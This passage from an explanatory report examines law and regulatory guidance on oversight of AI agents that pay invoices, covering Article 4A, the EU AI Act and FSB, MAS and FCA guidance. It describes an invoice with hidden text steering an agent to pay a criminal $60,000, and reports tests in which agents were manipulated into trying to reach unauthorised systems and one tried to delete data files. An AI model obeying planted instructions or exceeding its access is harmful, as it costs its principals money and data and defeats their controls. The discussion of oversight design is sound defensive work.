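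A hidden instruction is a harder case. Suppose a criminal emails an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent send $60,000 to the criminal's account. The company gave the agent permission to pay invoices, but nobody there intended this payment. A court might say that the company accepted the risk when it gave the agent the credentials, or that the payment was unauthorised because it fell outside the agent's task.

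The company could bear the loss even from an unauthorised payment if the bank followed a reasonable procedure. To use the exception in Article 4A, the company might argue that the criminal never got into its systems and only sent it a document. The bank could reply that he used the document to control the company's payment software. The exception fits stolen passwords much better than invoices that manipulate software, so either argument could succeed.

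It is also unclear what counts as commercially reasonable security for an agent. Banks look for changes in a customer's usual behaviour, but an agent may legitimately make 50 payments at three in the morning. A code sent to a phone provides little protection if the agent can read the code. If one agent creates a payment and another with the same instructions confirms it, a bank may have two electronic approvals without any independent decision.

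Other US laws on electronic transactions don't fill the gap. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, recognises contracts that software makes without a person reviewing each one. But it excludes transactions to the extent that Article 4A governs them.

A company can reduce the uncertainty through a written agreement with its bank. The agreement can require the bank to reject any payment that goes to an account outside an approved list, or that exceeds a set amount without a named employee's confirmation. If the bank accepts those limits and then ignores them, it can't show that it complied with the customer's instructions. The agreement won't settle whether an agent's payment was authorised, but it may stop the payment before a dispute arises.

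### Does the law require a person to approve each payment?

Since 1977, US securities law has required listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". It doesn't require individual approval of every payment. An approver who reviews a $64,000 invoice gives specific authorisation. A written rule that lets Larkfield release small payments after checking only a sample looks more like general authorisation.

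The company must still show that its batch rule is reasonable. The law describes reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Whether a batch rule meets that standard depends on the evidence for it, which is another reason to keep the sample results. The law that lets US federal agencies sample their vouchers is more specific, but it doesn't apply to companies.

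Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it.

This rule doesn't cover ordinary supplier payments, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying invoices or posting ledger entries. The list does include judging people's creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and deciding whether they qualify for essential public benefits. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't make Larkfield's anomaly tests high-risk.

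If a public agency uses AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay, that decision could be high-risk even though the payment afterwards is routine. A system that evaluates employees' performance could also be high-risk if the company uses the results to decide promotions. Calculating a salary from a contract and a timesheet is much more like paying a supplier.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires confirmation by two people only when an organisation uses certain systems to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no similar rule for large payments. A separate EU rule ties a bank's authentication code to the amount and payee, but it covers how a customer authorises a payment, whatever software prepared it.

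### What financial regulators recommend

Banks and insurers also have guidance written for them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June and the final text in October. The draft's suggestions for AI agents resemble several of Larkfield's controls.

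| FSB draft | Similar control at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value | $2,000 and $50,000 thresholds |
| Limits on agents' direct access to payment systems | A separate payment program holds the credential |
| An audit trail of agents' transactions | A stored version of each proposal and approval |
| Investigation of reviewers who approve everything | Planted errors and second readings |
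| Set conditions for changing the form of oversight | Normal, tightened and reduced sampling |

The draft defines oversight as "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves every decision, and "human-on-the-loop" when a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary. Single and dual approval are human-in-the-loop. Batch approval is closer to human-on-the-loop, because a person handles the exceptions and reads only a sample of the rest.

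The FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents in the final text, published on 15 October. The FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the right level of oversight also depends on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

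The final text leaves firms to choose the triggers. They can use the payment amount, but changed bank details or an irreversible payment may be better evidence of risk, as in Larkfield's routing tests. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a life insurer in the FSB's report whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A trigger based only on payment size would not have addressed either problem.

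The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some merit, because it encouraged firms to give each agent its own identity and limited permissions. But companies often raise an employee's approval limit after years of good work, and an agent can change much faster. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

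In the draft, the FSB says it doesn't intend to be prescriptive. That is sensible, because a bank that treated its suggestion of dual authorisation as a checklist item might add a second signature to payments that a rule could check better.

Vague principles have a drawback too, since a firm can call almost any threshold risk-based, including one it chose because it had too few reviewers. GAO objected to much the same thing when the US military's payment agency seemed to have based its sampling plan on the staff available. The FSB could let each firm set its own threshold and still expect it to explain how it did so and what errors get through.

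JPMorgan Chase concentrated on records in its response to the draft. It recommended that firms be able to attribute an AI agent's actions and distinguish them from those of people or traditional software. If Larkfield's AI system worked under a clerk's login, for example, the log would show that the clerk had prepared thousands of payments, and the auditor couldn't tell which ones she had handled herself.

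The FSB's practices are voluntary, and DIGIT reports that the FSB describes them as a flexible framework rather than binding international standards. They may still matter when a supervisor examines a bank, because the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisory practice (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Larkfield isn't a financial institution, so it can use the ideas without answering to a bank supervisor.

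In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed AI risk guidelines under which financial institutions would match their controls to an AI system's possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but how well an institution follows them can affect how risky MAS considers it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026, which is voluntary and not limited to finance. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an agent takes an action that is hard to reverse. It also asks organisations to check whether that oversight works, because people may come to trust an agent that has been reliable before.

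Britain's FCA has taken a less formal approach, publishing 20 short case studies of good and poor practice with AI that firms build themselves, buy from suppliers or use to support staff decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA calls its examples illustrative and leaves each firm responsible for responding proportionately to its own risks. A British bank that copied another firm's approval threshold would therefore have to explain why the amount suited its own payments.
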